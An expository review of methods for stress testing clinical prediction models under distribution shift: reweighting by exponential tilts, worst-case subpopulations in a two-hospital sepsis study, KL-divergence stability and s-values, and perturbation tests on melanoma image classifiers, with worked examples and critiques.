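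The same approach works for other yes-or-no variables, counts and measurements that follow a bell curve. It belongs to a family of changes called exponential tilts, which *Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024) traces to actuarial work in 1932. All of Thams and colleagues' shifts keep the support of the source data, meaning that the same combinations of values remain possible. For example, if every patient over 80 gets the test, adding any δ to their log-odds still leaves all of them tested.

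Testers can also use tilts to check the parts they assumed would stay fixed. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) uses a tilt to measure how much a conditional distribution differs between two populations that were assumed to share it. In the laboratory example, suppose a second hospital adopts the protocol, but its doctors are less likely to test sick patients, with the log-odds of testing lower by 0.5. They would test 62% of the sick instead of 73%, and the rule's accuracy would be 45% instead of 50%.

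A more ambitious approach is to model every variable. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) fit a causal model to the whole dataset, strengthen or weaken one relationship in it, and test the classifier on records simulated from the altered model. This requires linear relationships between the variables and no unrecorded common causes. Thams and colleagues need a statistical model only for the part that changes, so they make fewer modelling assumptions that could be wrong.

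### An approximation for small shifts

Reweighting estimates the loss for one chosen δ. To see how the loss behaves across many small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate it with a quadratic curve:

loss at δ ≈ loss at 0 + gδ + ½hδ².

The shift gradient g is the rate at which the loss starts to rise as δ moves away from zero. The shift Hessian h describes how that rate changes. With a separate δ for each of several variables or groups, g becomes a list of numbers and h a square table of them. Thams and colleagues prove that both are covariances in the source data, so the tester can estimate them without calculating any weights. When the same δ applies to everyone,

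g = E[ cov(ℓ, O | Y) ] and h = E[ cov(ℓ, (O − P(O=1 | Y))² | Y) ].

The gradient is positive when errors are more common among tested patients than among otherwise similar untested ones, because more testing then raises the loss. Among healthy patients, the crude rule is wrong exactly when there is a test, so the covariance is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. Among sick patients, the rule is right exactly when there is a test, so the covariance is −0.197. The groups are the same size, so g is 0, meaning that a tiny increase in testing in both groups adds as many errors among the healthy as it removes among the sick.

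The Hessian is about 0.091, which gives an approximate error of 0.269 + 0.045δ². The exact error is easy to calculate in this example, so the two can go side by side:

| Added to everyone's log-odds | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Exact error | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.310 | 0.314 |
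| 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.389 | 0.451 |

The approximation is very good for a shift of 1 and poor for a shift of 2. It also overstates the error under the original protocol, which adds 2 for healthy patients only, giving 0.556 instead of the correct 0.500.

Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation's error. For a single δ, the error is at most ½δ² times the largest change in h on the way to the shifted distribution. In the example, h falls from 0.091 to 0.040 when δ reaches 1, and to −0.025 when it reaches 2. The corresponding limits are about 0.025 and 0.23, while the actual errors are 0.005 and 0.06. The limit is therefore conservative, and for the larger shift it is too loose to be very useful.

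For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, there is little reason to prefer the approximation to reweighting when evaluating one known shift. In Thams and colleagues' simulations of test ordering, reweighting stayed close to the true loss even for large shifts, while the approximation diverged from it. Continuous variables are harder to reweight. If age follows a bell curve and its average rises by one standard deviation, the effective size of a sample of 10,000 falls to about 3,700. If the average rises by two, it falls to about 180. The smaller effective sample affects the approximation much less, so the approximation may have the smaller total error even though it is biased.

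### Searching for a damaging shift

The approximation is most useful when the tester doesn't know which shift to worry about. Thams and colleagues define a robustness set, which contains all the shifts produced by values of δ within stated limits, and search it for the shift with the highest loss. With many variables, searching by reweighting is slow and can stop at a shift that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. It also tends to pick shifts whose estimated loss is too high by chance. The quadratic approximation is much easier to maximise, and known algorithms do it quickly.

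They compared the two approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The search could adjust 31 log-odds that determined how common attributes such as glasses, baldness and lipstick were in different groups. Across 100 simulated datasets, the shifts found with the approximation lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points, from 91.2% to 87.4%. The shifts found with reweighting lowered it by only 2.2 points, but reweighting estimated accuracy under those shifts at 82.1%, when it was actually 88.9%.

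With much wider limits, the approximation also became unreliable. It predicted 47% accuracy under shifts where the true accuracy was 65%, while reweighting estimated 63%. Thams and colleagues' results therefore support using the approximation to find a shift and reweighting to estimate the loss under it. At the widest limits, however, the reweighting search found more damaging shifts than the approximation did, so this combination can still miss the worst one.

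The experiment differs from clinical testing because its images were synthetic. The researchers could generate new ones under each shift and check the true accuracy, which a clinical tester usually can't do. The method also covers only changes in recorded attributes. It could represent a change in how often patients with pneumonia have a portable X-ray, but not a new machine that makes the same lung look different.

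The result also depends heavily on the limits of the search. Thams and colleagues show this with their own model for the invented hospital. The model uses the test results and has an accuracy of 75%. With no limits, the worst shift is one in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do, and accuracy falls to 16%. They then let the change in testing for sick patients differ from the change for healthy patients by at most 1 in log-odds. Under that limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests nobody, and the model's accuracy there is 50%.

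Finally, they apply the same change to everyone and let the overall testing rate fall from 50% to no lower than 30%. The worst accuracy is then 69%. They suggest going through these rounds with clinicians and showing them the testing rates behind each result, so that the clinicians can reject unrealistic rates. This seems sensible, but the result then depends on the clinicians' judgement. If they rule out a change that later happens, the 69% will have been falsely reassuring.

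## How bad could performance get under plausible shifts?

Thams and colleagues limit a shift by how much it changes the log-odds of testing. Subbaswamy and colleagues limit it by a proportion of the source patients. If the tester chooses half, for example, the method looks for the half on whom the model does worst. The average loss on those patients is the worst-case loss, the highest average loss that any shift of the chosen kind and size could produce.

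### The worst half of the patients

The tester begins by sorting the variables into three groups:

- Immutable variables, written Z, keep the distribution they have in the source data.
- Mutable variables, W, may become more or less common among patients with the same Z.
- Dependent variables, V, are all the others. Given Z and W, they behave as before.

In the laboratory example, the disease is immutable, the test order is mutable and the test result is dependent. The shift changes only P(W | Z), the distribution of the mutable variable given the immutable one.

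The crude rule, which calls every tested patient sick, misclassifies 1,350 of the 5,000 sick patients and 1,350 of the 5,000 healthy ones. To find the worst half, the method must keep 2,500 sick and 2,500 healthy patients, so that the disease stays as common as before. Among the sick, it keeps all 1,350 patients the rule misclassifies and 1,150 it classifies correctly. It does the same among the healthy. The rule misclassifies 54% of the patients who remain, compared with 27% of the original ones.

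Keeping the patient mix fixed can change which patients make up the worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues looked for the 60% of patients on whom a real diagnostic model performed worst. When they let all the inputs shift together, this group had a very different age distribution from the source data, but the distribution stayed the same when they let only test orders shift.

The method may also select patients only by their immutable and mutable variables. Otherwise it could simply pick out the patients whom the model got wrong. Thams and colleagues note that any classifier with 80% accuracy would then have an accuracy of zero on its worst fifth, which says nothing about any particular shift. The method therefore works with μ(W, Z), the average loss among patients with the same values of W and Z. Write s for the chosen proportion, and let h(W, Z) be the share of such patients that the method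 keeps. The worst-case loss is the largest value of

E_P[ h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z) ] / s, subject to E_P[ h(W, Z) | Z ] = s.

This is another form of reweighting. Each patient in the worst half gets a weight of 2, and everyone else gets a weight of 0. No other weights of up to 2 would give a higher loss while keeping the distribution of Z the same. In general, if the worst group is a proportion s of patients, the weights can be as high as 1/s.

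### Estimating the worst-case loss

The tester has to learn two functions from the data. One is the expected loss μ(W, Z). The other is a cut-off η(Z), set so that a proportion s of the patients with the same Z have an expected loss above it. (Statisticians call this a conditional quantile.) The worst subsample consists of the patients above the cut-off for people like them, and the worst-case loss equals

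E_P[ η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) / s ].

In the laboratory example, simple averages are enough to estimate both functions. With continuous variables such as age, the tester needs machine learning. Putting machine-learning estimates straight into the formula can give a badly biased answer, partly because these methods usually pull predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, which can hide small groups with a high loss.

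Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this with what they call a debiased estimator:

1. Split the patients into several parts. The sepsis study below used ten.
2. For each part, estimate μ and η from the patients in all the other parts.
3. Select the patients in that part whose estimated expected loss is above their estimated cut-off.
4. Give each selected patient a score of η + (ℓ − η)/s, where ℓ is the patient's actual loss, and give everyone else a score of η. The average score over all patients is the estimate.

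The estimate of μ is used only to select patients. The average uses observed losses from patients whose data were not used to estimate μ. For the worst half in the laboratory example, the cut-off is 0 in both groups because the rule classifies more than half of each group correctly. Every misclassified patient then scores 2 and everyone else scores 0, so the average is again 0.54.

That example also has a problem with ties. The method has to select 1,150 of the 3,650 sick patients who had the test, but all 3,650 have the same expected loss, so no cut-off can separate them. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each expected loss. In their study, this number was at most 0.00001, and they prove that adding it can't change the worst-case loss by more than that maximum.

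They also prove that the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of patients, even if the errors of the two learned functions shrink more slowly, as long as those errors shrink faster than N^(−1/3). The tester can then calculate a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the functions improve too slowly, the interval may be wrong, and if they never approach the true functions, the estimate may be wrong too.

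The interval widens as the subsample shrinks, because the scores contain 1/s and the estimate uses fewer patients' losses. With 10,000 patients, the worst 39% contains 3,900 and the worst 5% only 500. Very small subsamples can also bias the estimate. The learned functions may smooth over a rare group with a very high loss, which makes the method underestimate the worst case.

### The two-hospital sepsis study

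Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency departments. They had records of 278,947 encounters over four years at one hospital, and 2.1% of them involved sepsis. The model used 17 features drawn from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They held out 10,000 patients for the stress test and trained the model on the rest. They treated age, sex and sepsis status as immutable and test orders as mutable.

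They then compared the results with a real change. Hospital B belongs to the same network and supplied 96,574 encounters. Its patients had similar ages, and 39% were female, compared with 42% at Hospital A. Doctors at both hospitals ordered white blood cell counts for nearly three-quarters of patients, but they ordered lactate for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B.

As the proportion fell, the worst subsamples at Hospital A contained more tested patients. At a proportion of 0.39, the testing rate reached 23%, the same as at Hospital B. If test ordering was the only relevant difference between the hospitals, the model's accuracy at Hospital B should have been at least as high as the worst-case accuracy at 0.39. The two accuracies were roughly equal, and the one at Hospital B was well within the 95% interval. It was also lower than the accuracy at Hospital A, as the method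 predicted.

This is encouraging, but it is one comparison, of one model at two hospitals in the same network. The match is also closer than expected in theory, because the worst-case accuracy is a lower limit. The real accuracy would reach it only if doctors at Hospital B ordered tests in almost the most damaging way possible for that proportion. Perhaps they did, but something else at Hospital B may also have lowered the accuracy.

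Prevalence is one possible explanation for the difference in accuracy between the hospitals. Sepsis affected 2.1% of patients at Hospital A and 2.8% at Hospital B, which the researchers count as similar. But a rule that calls nobody septic would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% accurate at Hospital B, a loss of 0.7 percentage points without any change in testing. The stress test held prevalence fixed, so it did not measure this effect. Since the researchers describe the loss from a doubling of the testing rate as small, 0.7 points could be a large part of the difference.

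The choice of immutable variables is another weakness. The study assumes that, apart from chance, only a patient's age, sex and sepsis status affect whether a doctor orders lactate. But a fast pulse or a fever probably prompts many orders. The vital signs should probably have been immutable too, for the same reason as age in the laboratory example.

### Accuracy as the measure of harm

Because sepsis status is immutable, 2.1% of patients in every worst subsample have sepsis. A model could miss all of them and lose only 2.1 points of accuracy, so a small fall in accuracy can accompany a large fall in sensitivity. Subbaswamy and colleagues' conclusion that the model is safe under a wide range of ordering patterns is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

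The method works with any loss that has a separate value for each patient, not just with accuracy, so a tester could weight a missed case of sepsis as heavily as twenty false alarms. A tester could also search among septic patients alone, where the error rate is one minus the sensitivity. Sample size is the difficulty, because only about 210 of the 10,000 held-out patients have sepsis, and the worst 39% of those is about 80 people.

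The same problem affects the study's two comparisons between models. In the first, the researchers trained another model on the same data with a method meant to make it stable when test ordering changes, then compared each model's accuracy on its own worst subsamples. The stable model did better as the subsamples became smaller, but the difference was statistically significant only at proportions of 0.1 or less. A proportion of 0.1 allows weights of up to 10, while 0.39, which matched Hospital B's testing rate, allows weights of up to about 2.6. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that the stable model would be more accurate after a change as large as the one between these two hospitals.

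The second comparison was with qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The original model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every proportion. This was a demanding test of the model in one respect, because the researchers used the subsamples that were worst for the model, not those that were worst for qSOFA. But the comparison doesn't show which of the two would miss fewer cases of sepsis, because a score that raises more alarms can be less accurate and still find more of the patients who have it.

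The study's most useful finding is that test orders were less correlated with sepsis in the smaller worst subsamples, so an order was a less reliable sign that the patient had sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test selectively. Doubling the number of tests did little harm to accuracy by itself. A hospital considering such a model should therefore ask which patients its doctors test, as well as how many.

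### Can a worst case be too bad to believe?

Thams and colleagues object that the worst subsample may represent a hospital that could never exist. They use the laboratory example to show this, with a model that also takes account of the test result. The crude rule gives the same worst-case testing rates, and its errors are easier to follow:

| Proportion kept | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Error of the rule |
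|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 75% | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% | 54% |
| 37% | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| 27% or less | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the worst half of patients, doctors already test healthy patients more often than sick ones. When the subset shrinks to 27% of patients, it contains only sick patients who were not tested and healthy patients who were. No hospital works like this, but someone stress testing a model might think that the worst quarter of patients is a moderate choice.

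The same proportion can also mean very different things in different datasets. In the sepsis study, the worst subsample at a proportion of 0.39 had a testing rate that matched a real hospital's. In the laboratory example, the same proportion means that doctors test 69% of healthy patients and 31% of sick ones. The tester couldn't detect this from the overall testing rate, which is 50% in every row of the table.

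A tester can avoid this by working out beforehand which testing rates a proportion allows. Thams and colleagues derive the limits. If doctors test a share p of the patients in some group, then at proportion s that share can become anything

from (p − 1 + s) / s to p / s,

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. For sick patients in the laboratory example, a proportion of one half allows any rate from 46% to 100%. For healthy patients, it allows any rate from 0% to 54%. A clinician who sees these ranges can say at once that they are too wide.

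When many variables are mutable, there may be no short list of rates to show. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) studies the subsamples on which a model performs worst, where a tester can select patients by any chosen inputs. It notes that the measure may be overly conservative when some patients are naturally close to one another. For example, the worst subsample could include everyone aged 71 and nobody aged 70, although no real change in a hospital's patients would separate the two ages.

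Clinicians can judge a subsample better if they have a description of it. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* presents AFISP, an algorithm that describes in readable terms the groups of patients on whom a model may do worse. The researchers applied it to a model that predicts patient deterioration and found significant differences in performance between groups. A description can help clinicians recognize an unrealistic subsample, but testers still need another way to decide how large a shift to allow.

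### Setting limits from observed differences

The natural reply to the objection is to allow only shifts no larger than those between real hospitals. The sepsis study did this by using Hospital B's testing rate to find the relevant proportion. Thams and colleagues also limit the shifts, by asking clinicians to reject unrealistic testing rates, and they regard the two methods as complementary. In their example, tighter limits raised the worst-case accuracy from 16% to 69%, so the choice of limits can greatly change the result.

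Few testers have data from a second hospital, and those who do would probably use it for external validation. One proposal is to estimate the size of the shift that the tester can't see from one that the tester can. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which studies how well one study's results carry over to another, includes a method that assumes the shift in outcomes given the inputs is no larger than the shift in the inputs. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns consumer panels simulated by language models, uses the same assumption to set a plausible maximum and cites Jin and colleagues (2025) for evidence that the assumption usually holds.

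Relying on this rule for a policy shift would be risky. Hospitals A and B had patients of similar age and sex, but one ordered lactate twice as often as the other. A tester who saw only ages and sexes would have expected a small change in lactate orders and set the limit much too low.

*Beyond Reweighting* also describes a more direct approach, which measures the difference in outcomes given the inputs between every pair of available studies and uses these differences to set the limit for a worst-case search. A hospital network could do the same with test orders by comparing, for each pair of hospitals, how often they test patients of the same age, sex and sepsis status.

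The next hospital's testing rate may still fall outside the range seen at known hospitals. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same group as n known hospitals, the chance that its rate is higher than all of theirs or lower than all of theirs is 2/(n + 1). That chance is 67% with two known hospitals and 18% with ten, and it doesn't fall to 5% until there are 39. A hospital in another network, with different habits and software, could easily be further outside the range than a random draw from the same group would be.

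### A worst case that is too mild

Limits can also exclude the shift that later occurs, and Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may then give false confidence. Their own way of setting limits can exclude the protocol in the laboratory example, which adds 2 to the log-odds of testing for healthy patients only and raises the crude rule's error to 50%.

Suppose a tester doesn't know about the protocol and assumes that any change in habits would affect sick and healthy patients alike. Even if the tester generously allows everyone's log-odds to move by up to 2 in either direction, the worst error within those limits is 39%. The hospital would adopt the protocol believing the error rate could not exceed 39%, and then find that the rule was wrong half the time.

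A worst subsample has the opposite fault here. The protocol gives some healthy patients a weight of 2.7, so the tester has to set the subsample proportion to about 37% (1/2.7) to cover the protocol's shift. But that setting also covers shifts in which doctors test fewer sick patients, which the protocol doesn't cause, and the worst-case error is 73%.

The difference comes more from which changes the tester allows than from the method. If the log-odds for sick and healthy patients can each move by up to 2 independently, the worst error is again 73%. If only the log-odds for healthy patients can move, it is 50%, which is correct. The worst-subsample method could also give 50% if the proportion were 37% for healthy patients and 100% for sick ones, although Subbaswamy and colleagues use a single proportion for everyone. To get the right answer with either method, the tester has to learn from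 people who work at the hospital that it might start testing more healthy patients while treating the sick as before.

Some changes fall outside the limits no matter how wide the tester sets them. The sepsis study allowed any pattern of test orders that its data could represent, but it could not have revealed the effect of the higher sepsis rate at Hospital B. Thams and colleagues add that a model with a small worst-case error can still have other faults. A model that infers a patient's race from an image might be objectionable even if its accuracy never fell.

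It therefore helps to publish the limits with the worst-case loss. In the sepsis study, the limits would be the testing rates for patients with and without sepsis in the worst subsample, and the fixed sepsis rate of 2.1%. A hospital that orders lactate for 40% of its patients, or where 6% of emergency patients have sepsis, could then see that the result doesn't apply to it.

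## How small a shift would make the model unacceptable?

To calculate a worst-case loss, the tester has to decide how large a shift to allow. Few people know whether half the patients, or a change of 2 in log-odds, is a sensible limit, but it is usually easier to say what error rate would be intolerable. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore fix the worst acceptable performance and define the model's stability as the size of the smallest shift that pushes performance below that level.

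A model is reassuring if only an unrealistically large shift would make it unacceptable. Scientists used similar reasoning about smoking. They found its link with lung cancer credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor, such as an unrecorded hormone, could have explained it away.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Namkoong and colleagues measure size by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If w is the weight that each patient gets in reweighting, the divergence is the average natural logarithm of w among the patients in the shifted population:

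KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln w] = E_P[w ln w].

The divergence is 0 if the population doesn't change, and it grows as patients who were rare in the old population make up more of the new one. If the new population includes types of patients that are absent from the source data, the divergence is infinite, so it can't show how large such a shift is.

The stability at a limit r is the smallest KL(Q‖P) among all shifted populations Q whose average loss is at least r. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients and a hospital would not accept 20%. The smallest shift that reaches the limit gives every misclassified patient a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Its divergence is

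0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044.

In general, the smallest shift weights each patient in proportion to e^(λℓ), where ℓ is that patient's loss and λ is just large enough to raise the average loss to the limit. This is another exponential tilt, like the shifts in the log-odds of testing.

### Equal error rates, unequal stability

The figure of 0.044 has a serious flaw. Every model with a 10% error rate has the same stability at this limit, because the shift can select exactly the patients the model misclassified.

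As with the worst-case loss, the solution is to let the shift select patients only by chosen characteristics. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are transfers from other hospitals, and only their share can change. Two models with the same average error can then differ greatly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error among other patients (90%) | 8% | 5% |
| Error among transfers (10%) | 28% | 55% |
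| Average error | 10% | 10% |
| Share of transfers at which the error reaches 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Stability at a limit of 20% | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Namkoong and colleagues tried this on data about low-income people from a US health survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 predicting whether a person has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The models had 396 inputs, but they let only ten core variables shift, including education, working hours and the number of home visits by health professionals. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the best model's.

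| Model | Error on held-out data | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

They then tested the models on later years, up to 2018. The LightGBM model got substantially worse, but the other two did not. LightGBM had relied too heavily on home visits, whose distribution changed a lot over the period. Choosing by stability would have correctly ruled out this model, even though it had the lowest error on held-out data.

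The sizes of the differences in stability were less informative. Logistic regression looked much more stable than the random forest, but the two performed similarly in later years. The random forest looked only slightly more stable than LightGBM but performed much better in those years. An error rate of 44% would also be far too high a limit for most clinical purposes. LightGBM was still the least stable model at the other limits tested, but even the lowest of these was 28%.

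### Rare, large losses

The tester doesn't have to search through all possible populations, because the stability also equals the largest value, over all λ, of

λr − ln E_P[e^(λℓ)].

In the example with a 10% error rate, the best λ is about 0.81, and the formula again gives 0.044. The tester can estimate the expectation by averaging e^(λℓ) over the source patients.

This average is hard to estimate when losses can be very large. Classification error is at most 1 per patient, but log loss has no upper limit because a model can give a tiny probability to an outcome that then occurs. Since e^(λℓ) grows exponentially with the loss, a few patients with very large losses can dominate the average. A sample of a few thousand patients may include none of them, which would make the model look more stable than it is.

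A higher limit makes the problem worse because it requires a larger λ. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are steadily rarer. Halving the error of the estimate takes four times as many patients if the limit is less than twice the average loss, but roughly sixteen times as many if the limit is four times the average. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator of stability can avoid this slowdown across distributions with similar tails. A hospital that asks how large a shift would make its model fail badly will therefore get a less precise answer than one that asks about a moderate decline with the same number of patients.

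### A certificate in place of a divergence

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* expresses how much shift a model can tolerate as a proportion of patients. The tester finds the smallest subsample size at which even the worst subsample has an acceptable loss, which means that every larger subsample does too. The paper calls this size a certificate of robustness, and smaller values are better.

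Take model A with a limit of 15%. The worst subsample includes all the transfers first and then fills up with other patients. If it makes up a proportion s of all patients, its error is

(0.10 × 0.28 + (s − 0.10) × 0.08) / s = 0.08 + 0.02/s.

Model A's worst-case error rate equals 0.15 when s is 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29. If errors depend only on whether a patient is a transfer, any group containing at least 29% of patients therefore has an error rate of 15% or less. For model B, the certificate is 0.50. Smaller groups can also stay within the limit. For example, a ward with 20% of the patients and no transfers would have an error rate of 8% under model A.

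Transfers make up 35% of model A's worst subsample at this size, and also 35% of the population found using the divergence at the same limit, where the stability is 0.23. The certificate and the divergence give the same tipping point when there are only two groups, but they can disagree when there are many, because a subsample of 29% caps every weight at about 3.5 and the divergence has no cap.

The certificate requires an estimate of the worst-case loss. The paper argues that the estimator Subbaswamy and colleagues used for their sepsis model is not really debiased, because they treat the cut-off as a separate quantity to learn and their proof mishandles it. The practical difference may be small, since a slight error in the cut-off has almost no effect on the worst-case loss.

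The paper reports the worst-case loss at different subsample sizes, so a reader who has set a limit on the loss could find the certificate. One experiment used data from 4,788 patients to predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose ideal dose can vary tenfold between patients. Linear regression did about as well as three other models, even on the worst 5% of patients, so there was little reason to prefer a more complicated one. But the loss on that 5% was up to six times the average. A hospital that would tolerate only twice the average loss could not get a certificate as low as 5% from such a model.

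The warfarin experiment had no later patients on whom to check the ranking, but an experiment with satellite images did have later data. Four classifiers of land use were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. One of them, based on a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images, had a much lower worst-case loss than the rest, though not the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, it was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. This supports using worst-case loss to choose between models, although classifying land use is very different from clinical prediction.

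### When a shift reverses a conclusion

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) apply the same idea to statistical findings, such as whether a treatment helps, in *The s-value*. They look for the smallest shift that would make an estimated quantity zero, so that its sign could change. The s-value is e^(−KL) for that shift. A value near 1 means a tiny shift would bring the quantity to zero, and a value of 0 means no permitted shift could.

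Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that statisticians use to show the value of plotting data, illustrates the s-value. All four datasets give a regression slope of 0.5 with the same p-value, but their s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. If only the inputs can shift, the first dataset's s-value also falls to 0, while the second's stays at 0.63. The second dataset follows a curve, so its slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

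A tester could use the s-value to check whether a new model would remain better than an old one. Suppose only the new model is right for 10% of patients, only the old one is right for 5%, and they agree on the rest. The s-value of the difference in accuracy is then

0.85 + 2√(0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99,

which corresponds to a divergence of less than 0.01. This calculation again lets the shift pick out individual errors, so a fairer version would use groups of patients.

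Based on experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which means a divergence below about 0.51. All three models in the health survey would pass, including the one that later deteriorated. This isn't a fair test of the rule, which concerns the signs of estimates, not error rates, but it is a reason not to use the same threshold for clinical models.

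### Wrong values as well as different patients

A laboratory machine that starts to read too high can produce values that no source patient had, and the divergence is then infinite. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow patients' values to change as well as their weights. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Each patient adds this much to the cost:

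θ₁ × w × (distance the patient's inputs move)² + θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1).

The second part, averaged over patients, is θ₂ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Patients' values cannot change if θ₁ is infinite, so only the patient mix can, and the mix cannot change if θ₂ is infinite. Each patient's outcome always stays as recorded.

Blanchet and colleagues used a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict death among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil in early 2020. To find which inputs the models were most sensitive to, they changed the values of one input at a time, along with the weight given to each patient, until the error rate reached 40%. Both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression seemed to predict survival for most young patients and death for most old ones, with predictions based too little on their symptoms and other illnesses. This made it accurate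 for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but its F1 scores in both groups were much lower when deaths and survivals counted equally. Training a separate model for each age group raised those scores substantially.

The experiment found a real weakness, but the sensitivity score needs careful interpretation. It measures how much an input must change to do harm, not how likely that change is. Hospitals rarely record a patient's age wrongly, for example, and old age does raise the risk of dying from COVID-19. The score also depends on units, because the tester has to decide how many years of age count as much as the presence of a cough. Choosing θ₁ and θ₂ requires another judgement about shifts, and most clinicians would find that judgement hard to check.

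### What a clinician can do with 0.044

A divergence of 0.044 means little until there is something to compare it with. Differences between real hospitals are the obvious choice, and Gupta and Rothenhäusler say that any threshold should generally depend on the shift expected between settings. The two hospitals in the sepsis study provide some figures, and the ward whose share of patients over 75 doubled provides an invented one:

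| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Sepsis rises from 2.1% to 2.8% of patients (Hospital A to B) | 0.001 |
| Women fall from 42% to 39% of patients (Hospital A to B) | 0.002 |
| Lactate orders rise from 11% to 23% of patients (Hospital A to B) | 0.058 |
| Patients over 75 rise from 20% to 40% of a ward | 0.105 |

The difference in lactate orders alone is larger than 0.044, but a model with a 10% error rate wouldn't necessarily reach 20% at Hospital B. Stability describes the most damaging shift of a given size, so a shift smaller than 0.044 can't push the error rate past the limit, but a larger one may be harmless. Subbaswamy and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy at Hospital B.

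The comparison must also use the same variables on both sides. Divergence adds up across unrelated variables, so ten changes like the one in lactate orders would total 0.58. A stability of 0.15 for changes in age and sex can therefore be compared only with differences in age and sex. Divergence also depends on direction, and for lactate orders it is 0.058 from Hospital A to Hospital B but 0.048 from B to A.

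A hospital network that compares its hospitals in pairs to set limits for a worst-case search could also calculate the divergence between each pair, using the variables that the stability test allowed to shift. If every divergence were well below the model's stability, a shift in those variables would be unlikely to make the model's loss unacceptable at a similar new hospital. This comparison is most useful when the new hospital has no data to share. If it can supply those variables for its own patients, the tester can estimate the loss directly by reweighting for a covariate shift.

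The tester can also describe the population at the tipping point, because the calculation gives a weight for every source patient. These weights show how old the patients would be, how many would have a lactate test and how many would be transfers. For model A, the error reaches 20% when transfers rise from 10% of patients to 60%. A doctor at a referral centre doesn't need to know that the divergence is 0.75 to judge whether that could happen there.

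## What happens when the inputs are altered directly?

Reweighting can't show how a model would handle a reading that no source patient had, but changing the inputs can. In a perturbation test, the tester alters every patient's data in the same way, for example by darkening each photograph or adding 20 to each glucose reading. The tester then reruns the unchanged model and compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes.

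Write T(x) for the altered version of a patient's inputs x. The alteration raises the average loss by the average, over all patients, of

ℓ(y, f(T(x))) − ℓ(y, f(x)).

The tester can also count the patients whose predicted risk crosses the decision threshold after the alteration. Overall performance may change little even when many decisions change. Suppose that darkening the photographs of 1,000 patients turns 60 correct decisions into wrong ones and 50 wrong decisions into correct ones. The error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, but 11% of patients get a different decision.

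### When the recorded outcome still applies

A tester can keep the recorded outcome if the alteration represents a change in the measurement and not in the patient. Rotating a photograph of a melanoma doesn't change the diagnosis. Adding 20 units to a glucose reading to represent sensor error doesn't change whether the patient's glucose fell dangerously low in the next hour. But if the 20 units represent a real difference in the patient's glucose, a dangerous low would be less likely, and the recorded outcome might no longer be right. The altered numbers are the same in both cases, so the tester has to decide what they represent.

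The altered input should also be one the model could receive in practice, and it should still contain the evidence for the diagnosis. If an image is so blurred that no doctor could see the melanoma, missing it doesn't show a flaw in the model. Some alterations suit only certain kinds of image. Mirroring a photograph of a mole leaves it realistic, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

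### Photographs of the same mole

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues built neural networks that distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists did. Their main model averaged the predictions of five networks. One test used 101 lesions that doctors at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco had referred for remote diagnosis. The researchers set the threshold at a predicted risk of 20.9%, which gave the model about the same sensitivity as dermatologists.

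The researchers then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Across three datasets, the median change in predicted risk was only 1.4 percentage points. Yet the predicted risk for 16 of the 101 lesions crossed the threshold in at least one altered version. Depending on the dataset, such changes led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. These proportions partly reflect how many alterations the researchers tried, because one changed prediction was enough for a lesion to count.

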